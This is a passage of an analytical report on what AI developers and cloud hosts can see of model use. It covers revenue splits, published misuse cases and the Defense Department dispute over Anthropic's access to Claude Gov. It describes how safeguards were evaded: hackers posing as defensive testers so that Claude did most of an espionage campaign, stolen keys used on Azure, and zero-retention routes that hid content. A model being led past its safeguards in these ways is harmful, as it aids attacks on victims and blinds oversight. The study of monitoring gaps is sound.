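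The choice between the two methods depends on who is the *principal* in a sale, meaning the party that controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, and who is an agent. Anthropic argues that it is the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for the service. That may be good accounting, but it doesn't show what Anthropic can monitor, because Anthropic can be the principal for a Bedrock sale even though it can't see the requests.

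Cloud companies' revenue figures have the same problem. If the developer is the principal, it books the full price, and the cloud company would normally book only its fee. If the cloud company is the principal, it would book the full price and treat the developer's share as a cost. Adding up what several clouds earn from different developers' models would therefore mix fees with full prices.

### From money to traffic

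Some cloud sales, such as those of Claude in Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, are developer-run. Anthropic's filing, as news outlets have reported it, doesn't separate these sales from host-run ones. So even with perfect accounts, the 48 per cent wouldn't be the share of Claude's use that Anthropic can't see.

Claude Platform on AWS dates from May 2026, so it could have added to the 2026 figure only in the last seven weeks of the half-year, and not to the 2025 figure at all. The 47 per cent for 2025, which leaves out Microsoft, is therefore probably close to the host-run share of that year's revenue, unless Anthropic's own service on Google Cloud was already selling well. For the first half of 2026, 48 per cent is a rough upper limit on that share, and no lower limit is documented. The limit is rough because Anthropic can also sell directly to a customer that runs the model elsewhere.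 A defence agency, for example, might pay Anthropic under its own contract and run Claude on an isolated network.

The hosts' share of revenue can also differ from their share of text because prices vary. Developers bill for usage in *tokens*, small chunks of text, and a dollar buys far more tokens from a small model than from a large one. If cloud customers favour cheaper models or negotiate bigger discounts, the hosts' share of text is higher than their share of revenue. Subscriptions could have the opposite effect, because someone who pays a flat monthly fee and uses Claude all day gets a lot of text per dollar. People on the free version of the chat app also add to direct use without adding revenue.

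The next table starts from the 48 per cent and shows the share of all text that hosts would process under different assumptions about these two unknowns. None of the inputs is an estimate of Anthropic's actual business.

| Portion of cloud sales that is developer-run | A dollar spent on developer-run services buys half as much text as one spent on host-run services | Same amount | Twice as much |
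|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 43% | 28% |
| 30% | 50% | 34% | 20% |

So the same revenue figure is compatible with hosts handling a fifth of the text or three fifths of it. Anthropic has only partial visibility into the rest, because zero data retention and resellers limit what it can learn from traffic on its own service.

Another way to measure use is to count people instead of text. A bank that gives Claude to 200 analysts and a phone app that gives it to five million people can each be a single Bedrock customer. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and about 250 that each brought in more than $10 million. It is hard to tell from those counts how many people typed the requests. To count the people it can't see, a developer would need figures from its customers as well as its hosts.

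A few large customers can shift these shares. Two unnamed companies each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and most of its big customers have no long-term contract. If one of those two had been buying through Bedrock and had switched to Claude Platform on AWS, the host-run share of revenue would have fallen by 12 percentage points. Anthropic would have been able to see that customer's traffic, but the share of sales through clouds would not have changed.

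### OpenAI, Google and the cloud companies

City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that OpenAI's models are sold through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but gives no breakdown. Anthropic's 48 per cent is a bad stand-in for OpenAI's figure. OpenAI has a huge consumer business in ChatGPT, which would tend to lower the hosts' share, but it also has a long partnership with Microsoft, which runs its models on Azure. If OpenAI does publish a split, readers will need to know which partner sales it books net and what portion of them it keeps before they can convert the split into a share of spending, let alone of use.

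The split between direct and cloud sales matters less for Gemini, because Google both develops and hosts it. A more useful number would be the share of Gemini traffic from customers with a Master Agreement, who are mostly exempt from prompt logging.

The large figures about Anthropic in Amazon's reports to investors can't be used to work out how much other companies spend on Claude through Bedrock. Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026 includes $18 billion of investments in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes, but that is the value of Amazon's own stake. Sean calculates that the $110 billion Anthropic has committed to spend as an AWS customer equals about 19 per cent of AWS's backlog, the work that customers have ordered and AWS hasn't yet delivered.

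The most direct evidence would be a count of tokens by service. AWS must count Bedrock tokens to bill for them, and Anthropic can count the tokens on its own service. The two companies could publish the host-run share of Claude's use without revealing prompts or customer names. They may prefer not to, because rivals would learn how well each channel was selling.

### What usage studies leave out

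Developers also study how people use their models, as Anthropic does in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude for work. To learn what a conversation was about, researchers need its text or at least an automated summary. Under AWS's terms, Anthropic gets neither from Bedrock, so a study based on Anthropic's own records can't include Bedrock conversations, except perhaps those that AWS shared briefly in June 2026.

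Similarly, a study of ChatGPT conversations covers only ChatGPT. OpenAI would need separate data to describe use of its API, and Microsoft's help to describe use through Azure.

The share of use that passes through hosts matters because people who use a model through a host probably use it differently. They are mostly at work, often using software that another company wrote. Suppose coding makes up 50 per cent of use on the developer's own services and 80 per cent on hosts' services, and hosts handle 40 per cent of all use. Coding would then make up 62 per cent of all use, but a study of the developer's own services would find 50 per cent. Sampling ten times as many conversations from those services would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

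Studies of API traffic presumably reflect host-run use better than studies of a chat app do, since both the API and the hosts serve mainly businesses. They could still miss the customers with the strictest confidentiality rules, such as banks and hospitals, if those customers choose a host to keep their text away from the developer. A host could supply the missing data by running the developer's classifier on its own traffic and sending back only totals. For older Claude models on Bedrock, AWS would have to classify each request as it passed through, because it keeps no copy to study later.

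## What published misuse cases reveal about where abuse is found

None of the 44 or so cases of Claude misuse in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) clearly happened on a service run by a cloud company, although cloud marketplaces bring in about half of Anthropic's revenue. The best-documented case on such a service comes from Microsoft and concerns OpenAI's image generator.

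The misuse cases published in threat-intelligence reports are good evidence of how a company noticed misuse and what it was able to see, but poor evidence of how much misuse there is or where most of it happens. They are like case reports in medicine. A doctor's report of one strange illness can show that the illness exists and how it progressed, but counting such reports is not a good way to learn how many people are ill.

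### What the companies have published

Anthropic published earlier reports in March, August and November 2025. In August, Anthropic (2025) described several cases, including a shop for stolen payment cards and a romance-scam bot. The November report covers a single espionage campaign. The September 2026 report is much broader, covering cases from hacking and propaganda to weapons software. In it, Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese AI labs of training their models on Claude's answers without permission.

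OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) came out in February, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) followed in June with 10 cases. Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the June report covers three months. OpenAI published another report under the June title in October. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, lists eight case studies, mostly scams and covert propaganda.

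Google draws on a wider range of evidence. Its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, published *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) in November and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covering the last quarter of 2025, the following February. For the May edition, the group used evidence from Gemini, its own research and Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists another edition, which covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools.

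Microsoft's main case is a lawsuit, which it set out in Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025).

The table records what each company states about its cases. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's 2025 reports, the entries come from summaries, so a case study later in a report may include details the table marks as "not stated".

| Report | Period | Cases | Where the misuse happened | First lead | Action | Host mentioned? |
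|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From July 2024 | 1 | Azure OpenAI, host-run | Microsoft noticed prohibited content made with customers' keys | Lawsuit, website seizure | Yes, Microsoft is the host |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI's models, route not stated | Not stated | Disruption, details not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Three months | 10 | OpenAI's models, route not stated | Not stated | Disruption, details not stated | Not stated |
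| Anthropic, August 2025 | Not stated | "Several" | Claude, route not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | ChatGPT | Not stated | Account bans | Not stated |
| Google, November 2025 | Updates a January 2025 report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One campaign | 1 | Claude Code, route not stated | Anthropic; trigger not stated | Disruption, details not stated | Not stated |
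| Google, February 2026 | October to December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Disabled accounts | Not stated |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Not stated | 8 | OpenAI's models, route not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, May 2026 | Since February 2026 | Not stated | Gemini and other tools | Break-in investigations, Gemini and Google's research | Disabled accounts | Not stated |
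| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | About 44 | Mostly accounts that Anthropic could ban | Mostly Anthropic; outside tips in two cases | Mostly account bans | Only unnamed "ZDR partners" |

Developers seldom say whether a request came through their chat app, their API or another company's service, though the action they took is sometimes a clue. When OpenAI writes that it banned a group of accounts, those accounts were presumably on its own services, because it can't close an Azure account.

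Anthropic explains most fully how it found cases in the September report's section on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Seven of the nine cases there began with Anthropic's own detection or investigations, one with a tip from OpenAI, and one with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Four of the six weapons cases also came from internal investigations. For most of the hacking and surveillance cases, Anthropic says only that it identified the activity.

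Anthropic doesn't credit a cloud company with any of these leads. Cloud companies appear in the cases only as places where attackers rented ordinary computers. One hacker used ten AWS machines to search phone apps for passwords and keys, and a fraudulent dating network kept part of its system on Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads. These could include hosts that sent tips Anthropic never mentioned, but there is no public example of this.

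### An espionage campaign on Anthropic's own service

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company found and stopped a group it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, and Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work by itself, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

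SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers used Claude Code and automated work ranging from surveying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state.

Anthropic could hardly have written this account without seeing the traffic. Investigators had to read the operators' prompts to learn the cover story, and follow whole sessions to see how rarely a person stepped in and estimate Claude's share of the work. They also had to connect work on many targets before they could describe it as one campaign. Outsiders can't easily check the 80 to 90 per cent figure because they don't have the transcripts.

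A victim would have known far less. A bank that found the intruders on its network might have worked out what they took, but it couldn't have learned from its own records who else they had targeted or how much of the work a model was doing.

If the group had bought an older Claude model through Amazon Bedrock instead, Claude could still have refused, since much of its caution comes from training and applies wherever the model runs. But the cover story got past that training. Under AWS's terms of October 2026, nobody would have kept the sessions for an investigator to review.

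Claude Code can also send requests through Bedrock, so the group's use of it doesn't show which route the requests took. But the detail in Anthropic's account makes it very likely that they went through Anthropic's own service.

By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the method used in this case among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone activists. A developer that had never seen this first case would have had a harder time recognising the later ones.

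### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service. Its investigation found that thieves had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft still doesn't know how they got all of the keys. The thieves and their own customers used the keys and OpenAI's DALL-E model to make thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

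Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network it calls Storm-2139. Some members built the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers made the images.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on 19 December 2024, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* reports. It filed the case under seal, and the court unsealed it in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on.

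The seizure seems to have caused a panic. Microsoft watched members speculate in their chat channels about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One sender claimed that a single access service had more than 3,500 users.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases.

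This is good evidence that a host can catch misuse without the developer's help. Microsoft doesn't mention OpenAI in its account of the discovery. As the host, it had both the content and the customer records it needed. According to the complaint, Azure stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. Microsoft also knew which company owned each key, so it could tell a customer's normal use from a thief's.

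The customer records mattered as much as the images. Microsoft later found three more people who had gained access unlawfully but didn't appear to have made anything prohibited. A classifier that detected only harmful images would have had nothing to flag.

Microsoft's success also depended on its customers' settings. A customer with Microsoft's approval could turn off abuse monitoring, and Azure then stored none of that customer's prompts or images. If the thieves had stolen keys only from such customers, Microsoft might have discovered the theft from an unusual bill, but it would have had much less evidence of what the thieves made.

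Microsoft could see only its own part of the network. According to the complaint, one defendant's tool was built to use Google Cloud, and two other defendants' tools were built to use several companies' AI services. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI among the other targets. Finding out how much the same people did on those services would require combining several companies' records.

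### OpenAI's tip about Kenya

One case in Anthropic's September report began when OpenAI told Anthropic about "recidivist activity" on OpenAI's platform, which presumably means that someone had resumed conduct OpenAI had already acted against. Anthropic then searched its own service for coordinated political posting in Kenya and found one operator writing tweets in batches of exactly 50.

Many of the tweets praised Kenya's energy minister for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people, and used the same method to promote shops.

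Anthropic removed the account and built a way to detect similar behaviour. It found no sign that the tweets influenced real people, and gave the operation the lowest of six ratings for reach. Anthropic thinks the operator may have been aligned with the ruling coalition, but couldn't identify the organisation responsible.

The operation was small. A batch of 50 cheerful tweets about electricity prices looks like ordinary marketing, so Anthropic might well have ignored it without OpenAI's tip. Anthropic doesn't disclose what OpenAI sent, but a short description of the behaviour could have been enough, because Anthropic had its own records to search.

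A similar tip to a host wouldn't always work as well. If Anthropic warned AWS about a customer using an older Claude model on Bedrock, AWS could examine the account but would have no stored text to read. If AWS warned Anthropic, Anthropic could look for the same person on its own service, but it couldn't study the original misuse unless AWS had kept some of the text and was willing to share it.

Companies have good reason to exchange tips because many operations use more than one model. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that two operations of apparent Chinese origin had used, or tried to use, another US lab's models as well as OpenAI's. By October, OpenAI was seeing this increasingly often, and it raised the point again in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026).

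The fraudulent dating network is an extreme example. Its operators used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. They used a second company's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and an image-editing model to make profile pictures. The instructions Claude received looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other labs.

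### How cases get into a report

A company can only write about misuse it has detected, and some kinds are much easier to detect than others. Anthropic says that operators working for Alibaba sent Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. A person who asks a few dangerous questions in a month leaves much less evidence.

Most accounts that companies ban for misuse probably never appear in a published case study. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, while the September report describes about six hacking groups. These numbers can't be used to calculate the share of bans that are published, because the periods differ and a single group may hold many accounts. Anthropic also writes that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

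Companies also prefer to publish cases in which they know who was responsible. Some of Anthropic's best-attributed cases depend on the users' carelessness. For example, Iranian propagandists hid their location when they opened their accounts, but then repeatedly told Claude which institution they worked for. If they had been more discreet, Anthropic might have banned their accounts without learning who they were.

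The newest misuse also tends to be missing from published cases, because a company that publishes while an investigation is open may warn the suspects. This is presumably why Microsoft filed its complaint under seal. Cases that the police have asked a company to keep quiet about tend to be missing too.

In its five biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and most of the biological agents. The people involved are working scientists who may have meant no harm, and Anthropic feared that identifying them or their labs could put them at risk. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

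Hosts have other reasons to stay silent. If thieves misuse a model with a stolen key, the host's customer is a victim and may also have been careless. Microsoft disclosed the states where some customers whose keys were stolen were based, but not their names. A cloud company that advertises privacy might also prefer not to remind customers that its staff can read flagged requests.

Developers, by contrast, have reasons to publish. Anthropic argues in the September report that safe access to advanced biology capabilities requires checking who users are and retaining some of their data. Customers had objected to Anthropic's retention rules over the summer. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and they support a policy it wanted, though that doesn't make them false.

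### Little misuse, or little reported?

Host-run services may attract less misuse. Their customers are mostly businesses, and opening a business account with a cloud company is more trouble than signing up for a chatbot. People have little reason to go to that trouble if an easier route works. Many of the people in Anthropic's report took easier routes. One Iranian operator used free Claude accounts, and others used consumer subscriptions or bought access from unofficial resellers.

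Stolen keys weaken this argument, because a thief doesn't have to open an account. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. Criminals linked to the hacking collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. If that environment included access to AI models, they could presumably have used those too. Storm-2139 did much the same on Azure with keys alone.

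The other explanation is that misuse happens on host-run services, but few people see it or write about it. Apart from one case of unauthorised training, every case in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. If the same misuse had happened on Bedrock, neither Anthropic nor AWS would have had a copy of most of it.

One of the biology cases comes close to showing misuse in a channel like this. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that might help it spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content.

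Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator was back within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through "ZDR partners" (ZDR means zero data retention). Anthropic doesn't say whether these partners were cloud hosts or companies with zero retention on its own API. It still learned a good deal about the platform, perhaps because the platform's developers also used accounts outside the zero-retention service. If they had avoided those accounts, Anthropic might have had only the blocked request.

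Misuse that a developer can't see can still be punished, because hosts have their own security teams. The Storm-2139 case shows that hosts can find abuse, take it to court and identify suspects in several countries. Most enforcement is less dramatic, and a host that warns or suspends a customer may never tell anyone else, so there would be few public cases even if hosts were catching nearly all misuse.

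Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the major operations of the company's Digital Crimes Unit, and Storm-2139 is the only entry about misuse of a model that Microsoft hosts. The unit had added six more operations by June 2026, all on other kinds of cybercrime. But the list covers operations big enough for lawsuits or international police work, not ordinary suspensions.

How much a host can catch also depends on the type of misuse. Billing records alone might reveal a lab sending millions of requests a day, but not the Kenyan operator, who would have looked like any small marketing client. Monitoring also helps developers learn what their next models should refuse. If AWS suspends someone for asking Claude about viruses and tells nobody, the public is just as safe as if Anthropic had done it, but Anthropic doesn't learn from the case.

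Some misuse on host-run services is probably going unseen or unpublished. The Storm-2139 case shows that misuse happens on these services, and stolen keys remove the main obstacle to it. It is much less clear whether host-run services have as much misuse as developers' own services or only a small fraction of it.

The most direct way to find out whether misuse is rarer on Bedrock would be to search both services equally hard. Suppose Anthropic and AWS ran the same classifier on samples of their traffic, and human reviewers checked the results. If the reviewers confirmed 30 misusing accounts per 100,000 on Anthropic's service and 3 per 100,000 on Bedrock, misuse would look about ten times rarer on Bedrock. If they confirmed 30 per 100,000 on both, the shortage of published Bedrock cases would have to come from weaker detection or from cases being found but not published.

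Anthropic may already have some of this evidence. Google says it sends Anthropic the logs of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its cloud, so Anthropic could compare them with its own traffic to the same models. But Anthropic found almost no misuse of these models anywhere, which it attributes to their stronger safeguards. With so little misuse to compare, it would learn little about Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

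Hosts could run an easier test using public information. For many of its cases, Anthropic publishes technical clues, such as web domains and network addresses that the culprits used. A host could check these against its own customer and connection records without reading any prompts, then publish the number of matches. If several hosts found almost none, that would be real evidence that these groups don't use their services.

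Investigators who work for victims can also provide evidence. In the spring of 2026, Google identified an attacker with a previously unknown software exploit that it believes AI helped develop, and it may have prevented a large attack. When investigators like Mandiant's recover an attacker's tools, they sometimes find the keys the tools used. They could record whether each key was for a developer's service or a host's. If a third of the keys were for host-run services, but almost none of the published cases involved those services, the likely reason would be weaker monitoring or less disclosure by hosts.

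## What government deployments show about lost access

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department has produced the clearest public evidence that a developer may know little about its own model once a government runs it. Anthropic's executives said in sworn statements that they couldn't read the department's prompts, or change or switch off a model it was using. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but it later dropped that argument and didn't dispute the statements.

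Government deployments matter for monitoring because the customer controls everything around the model and has unusually strong reasons to deny the developer access. Government use isn't itself misuse. Much of it is presumably office work, and some activities a developer forbids to the public, such as breaking into foreign computers, can be lawful for a spy agency.

### How models reach government users

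A government agency can buy the same commercial product as any business, and it then gives the developer or host the same access to its traffic as other business customers do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using an ordinary Claude model that refused some of the agency's prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, relies mostly on facts that neither side disputed.

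Cloud companies also run government regions, data centres that meet stricter security rules. In June 2025 federal officials approved Claude for unclassified work at the highest levels of cloud security certification. This certification covers how well a system protects data, not who may read the logs. Access to the logs depends on who runs the service and what the contract allows.

Agencies can also use a model through a contractor's software. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic delivers the model to the department or its main contractor and then has no part in running it.

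Classified work requires separate networks and people with security clearances. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it the Top Secret clearance that let it support such projects.

| Route | Who runs the system | Who can inspect the logs | Can the developer change or stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial account | The developer or a host | Whoever processes the requests, within the commercial terms | Yes, on a developer-run service |
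| Government cloud region | Usually a cloud company | Presumably the agency and the cloud company; the developer only if the contract allows it | Depends on the contract |
| Contractor's platform for the Defense Department | The contractor or the department | Presumably the contractor and the department; not Anthropic | Not in Anthropic's case |
| Classified network | The department or a contractor | Only people with clearance and the department's permission | Not in Anthropic's case |

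There is little good public data on the scale of this use. Anthropic's agreement with the department in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is up to $50 million per half-year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. But the agreement may not cover what contractors pay for Claude when they build it into military products.

Anthropic gave the court a far larger figure, saying it feared that the government's measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That estimate includes business from defence contractors that might stop using Claude altogether, even for work unrelated to the military, so it is weak evidence of how much the military itself used Claude.

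Federal use of Anthropic's products was widespread. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using them in February 2026, about a dozen agencies outside the military moved to block or remove them, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model that spring, while the dispute continued.

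### What Anthropic could see and change

Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave the fullest description of the company's access in a sworn declaration to the court. Ramasamy said that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can't update it the way companies update ordinary software. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement.

The department and its cloud suppliers then test the new model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's answers and earlier baselines. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but doesn't run or supervise these tests, so it learns only what the department chooses to share about the model's performance.

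Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score and records it, but the safeguard can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. Someone at the department or a contractor could presumably use the scores to look for a rogue employee or a stolen login, but it isn't clear whether anyone does.

Anthropic's main remaining influence is the caution it trains into Claude, but even that seems weaker in government versions. The court said the CDC's prompts were refused because the agency was using a commercial model instead of Claude Gov, which suggests that Claude Gov refuses less.

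Feedback from customers can't make up for the missing logs, because customers mostly have reason to report only problems that get in the way of their work. That is presumably why Anthropic heard about the CDC's refused prompts. An official who uses Claude to track a former spouse has no reason to report it.

Anthropic had a motive to deny having access, but the department controlled the systems and could have produced any evidence it had of a back door. The department had set out to audit Anthropic's technology for malicious intrusions, and it didn't claim to have found any. The sworn statements are therefore more convincing than a company's description of itself usually is.

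### From contract talks to two court rulings

The dispute began over which uses Anthropic should allow. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

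On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger and essential to national security.

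Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the label on X. Hegseth also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

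The department based the label on two laws, an older procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after the memo's date, Michael emailed Amodei that the sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and that the administration then removed the labels at issue in her case. But the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court with sole authority over the 2018 law, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under that law. MeriTalk reported that the split decisions excluded Anthropic from defence contracts but left it free to work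 for other agencies.

Lin's final ruling in August mostly favoured Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the older law didn't apply because it concerns covert sabotage by an adversary.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

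On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court hadn't decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

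### The government's answer on access

At first the government argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during combat. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour, and the government repeated the warning in its first court filing, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. On 17 March Michael told the court under oath that such interference was "reasonably likely".

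A week later, Michael's next declaration left this claim out and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. In a later filing, the government wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). The government now described the danger as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lawfare's account of a hearing described a milder form of the worry, that Anthropic might build in undisclosed guardrails to enforce its own rules.

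The courts gave this argument different weight. Lin pointed out that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it. The D.C. Circuit majority answered Anthropic's "kill switch" argument by saying that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

Both points seem right. The department can reject any one update, but models improve so quickly that rejecting all of them would soon leave it with an obsolete model. Anthropic therefore has some influence over what the department's next model will do, but this doesn't help Anthropic learn how anyone is using the current one. For example, it could train Claude to refuse certain kinds of surveillance and never find out whether an official had asked for them.

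### Restrictions that Anthropic couldn't check

The restrictions on military use were already looser than those for the public. Anthropic's policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The court called the remaining restrictions "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

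If an analyst used Claude Gov to combine the phone locations and purchases of 100,000 Americans, the evidence would be in the prompts and data the analyst gave Claude, and only the department or its contractor would have them. Anthropic could complain about a breach of contract only after a whistleblower, a journalist or a contractor told it what happened.

Anthropic would have seen the same amount of this whether it had accepted "all lawful uses" in February or the department had accepted Anthropic's two bans. The negotiations decided which uses would break the contract, but Anthropic needed access to logs to detect a breach, and neither version of the disputed terms would have given it that access.

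Even a requirement to ask permission wouldn't have helped much, because Anthropic would still have depended on the department to ask. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. He saw this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

The record contains one example of how a developer might hear about a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic submitted media reports in the D.C. case which said it had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

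Anthropic couldn't read the department's prompts, so whatever it knew about the operation probably came from people or the press. The department then cited Anthropic's questions as a reason to distrust it. A developer that hears about possible misuse from a contractor might now hesitate to ask about it, which would weaken one of the few ways it has to learn about an isolated deployment.

### OpenAI's terms for classified work

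OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that OpenAI's models will run only in the cloud, that OpenAI will run its own "safety stack" (presumably the classifiers and other safeguards around a model), and that OpenAI employees with security clearances will stay "in the loop".

The cloud-only rule keeps the models off "edge" hardware, such as computers in drones or vehicles, where OpenAI might be unable to maintain its safeguards. On central servers, a classifier could check requests and block them, which the monitor in Claude Gov couldn't do. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards and isn't supplying models with the guardrails off.

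OpenAI argues that its restrictions are more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. If the safeguards work as OpenAI describes, that is probably true, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its rules on a deployed model. Amodei reportedly disagreed, calling the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information claims to have published. Neither company is a neutral judge, because they were competing for the same customer.

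How much OpenAI can see depends on what "in the loop" means. The phrase could mean that employees read flagged prompts every day, or that engineers help install the model and look at a prompt only when something breaks. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that OpenAI was sending engineers to work with the department on the models' safety, which fits either meaning.

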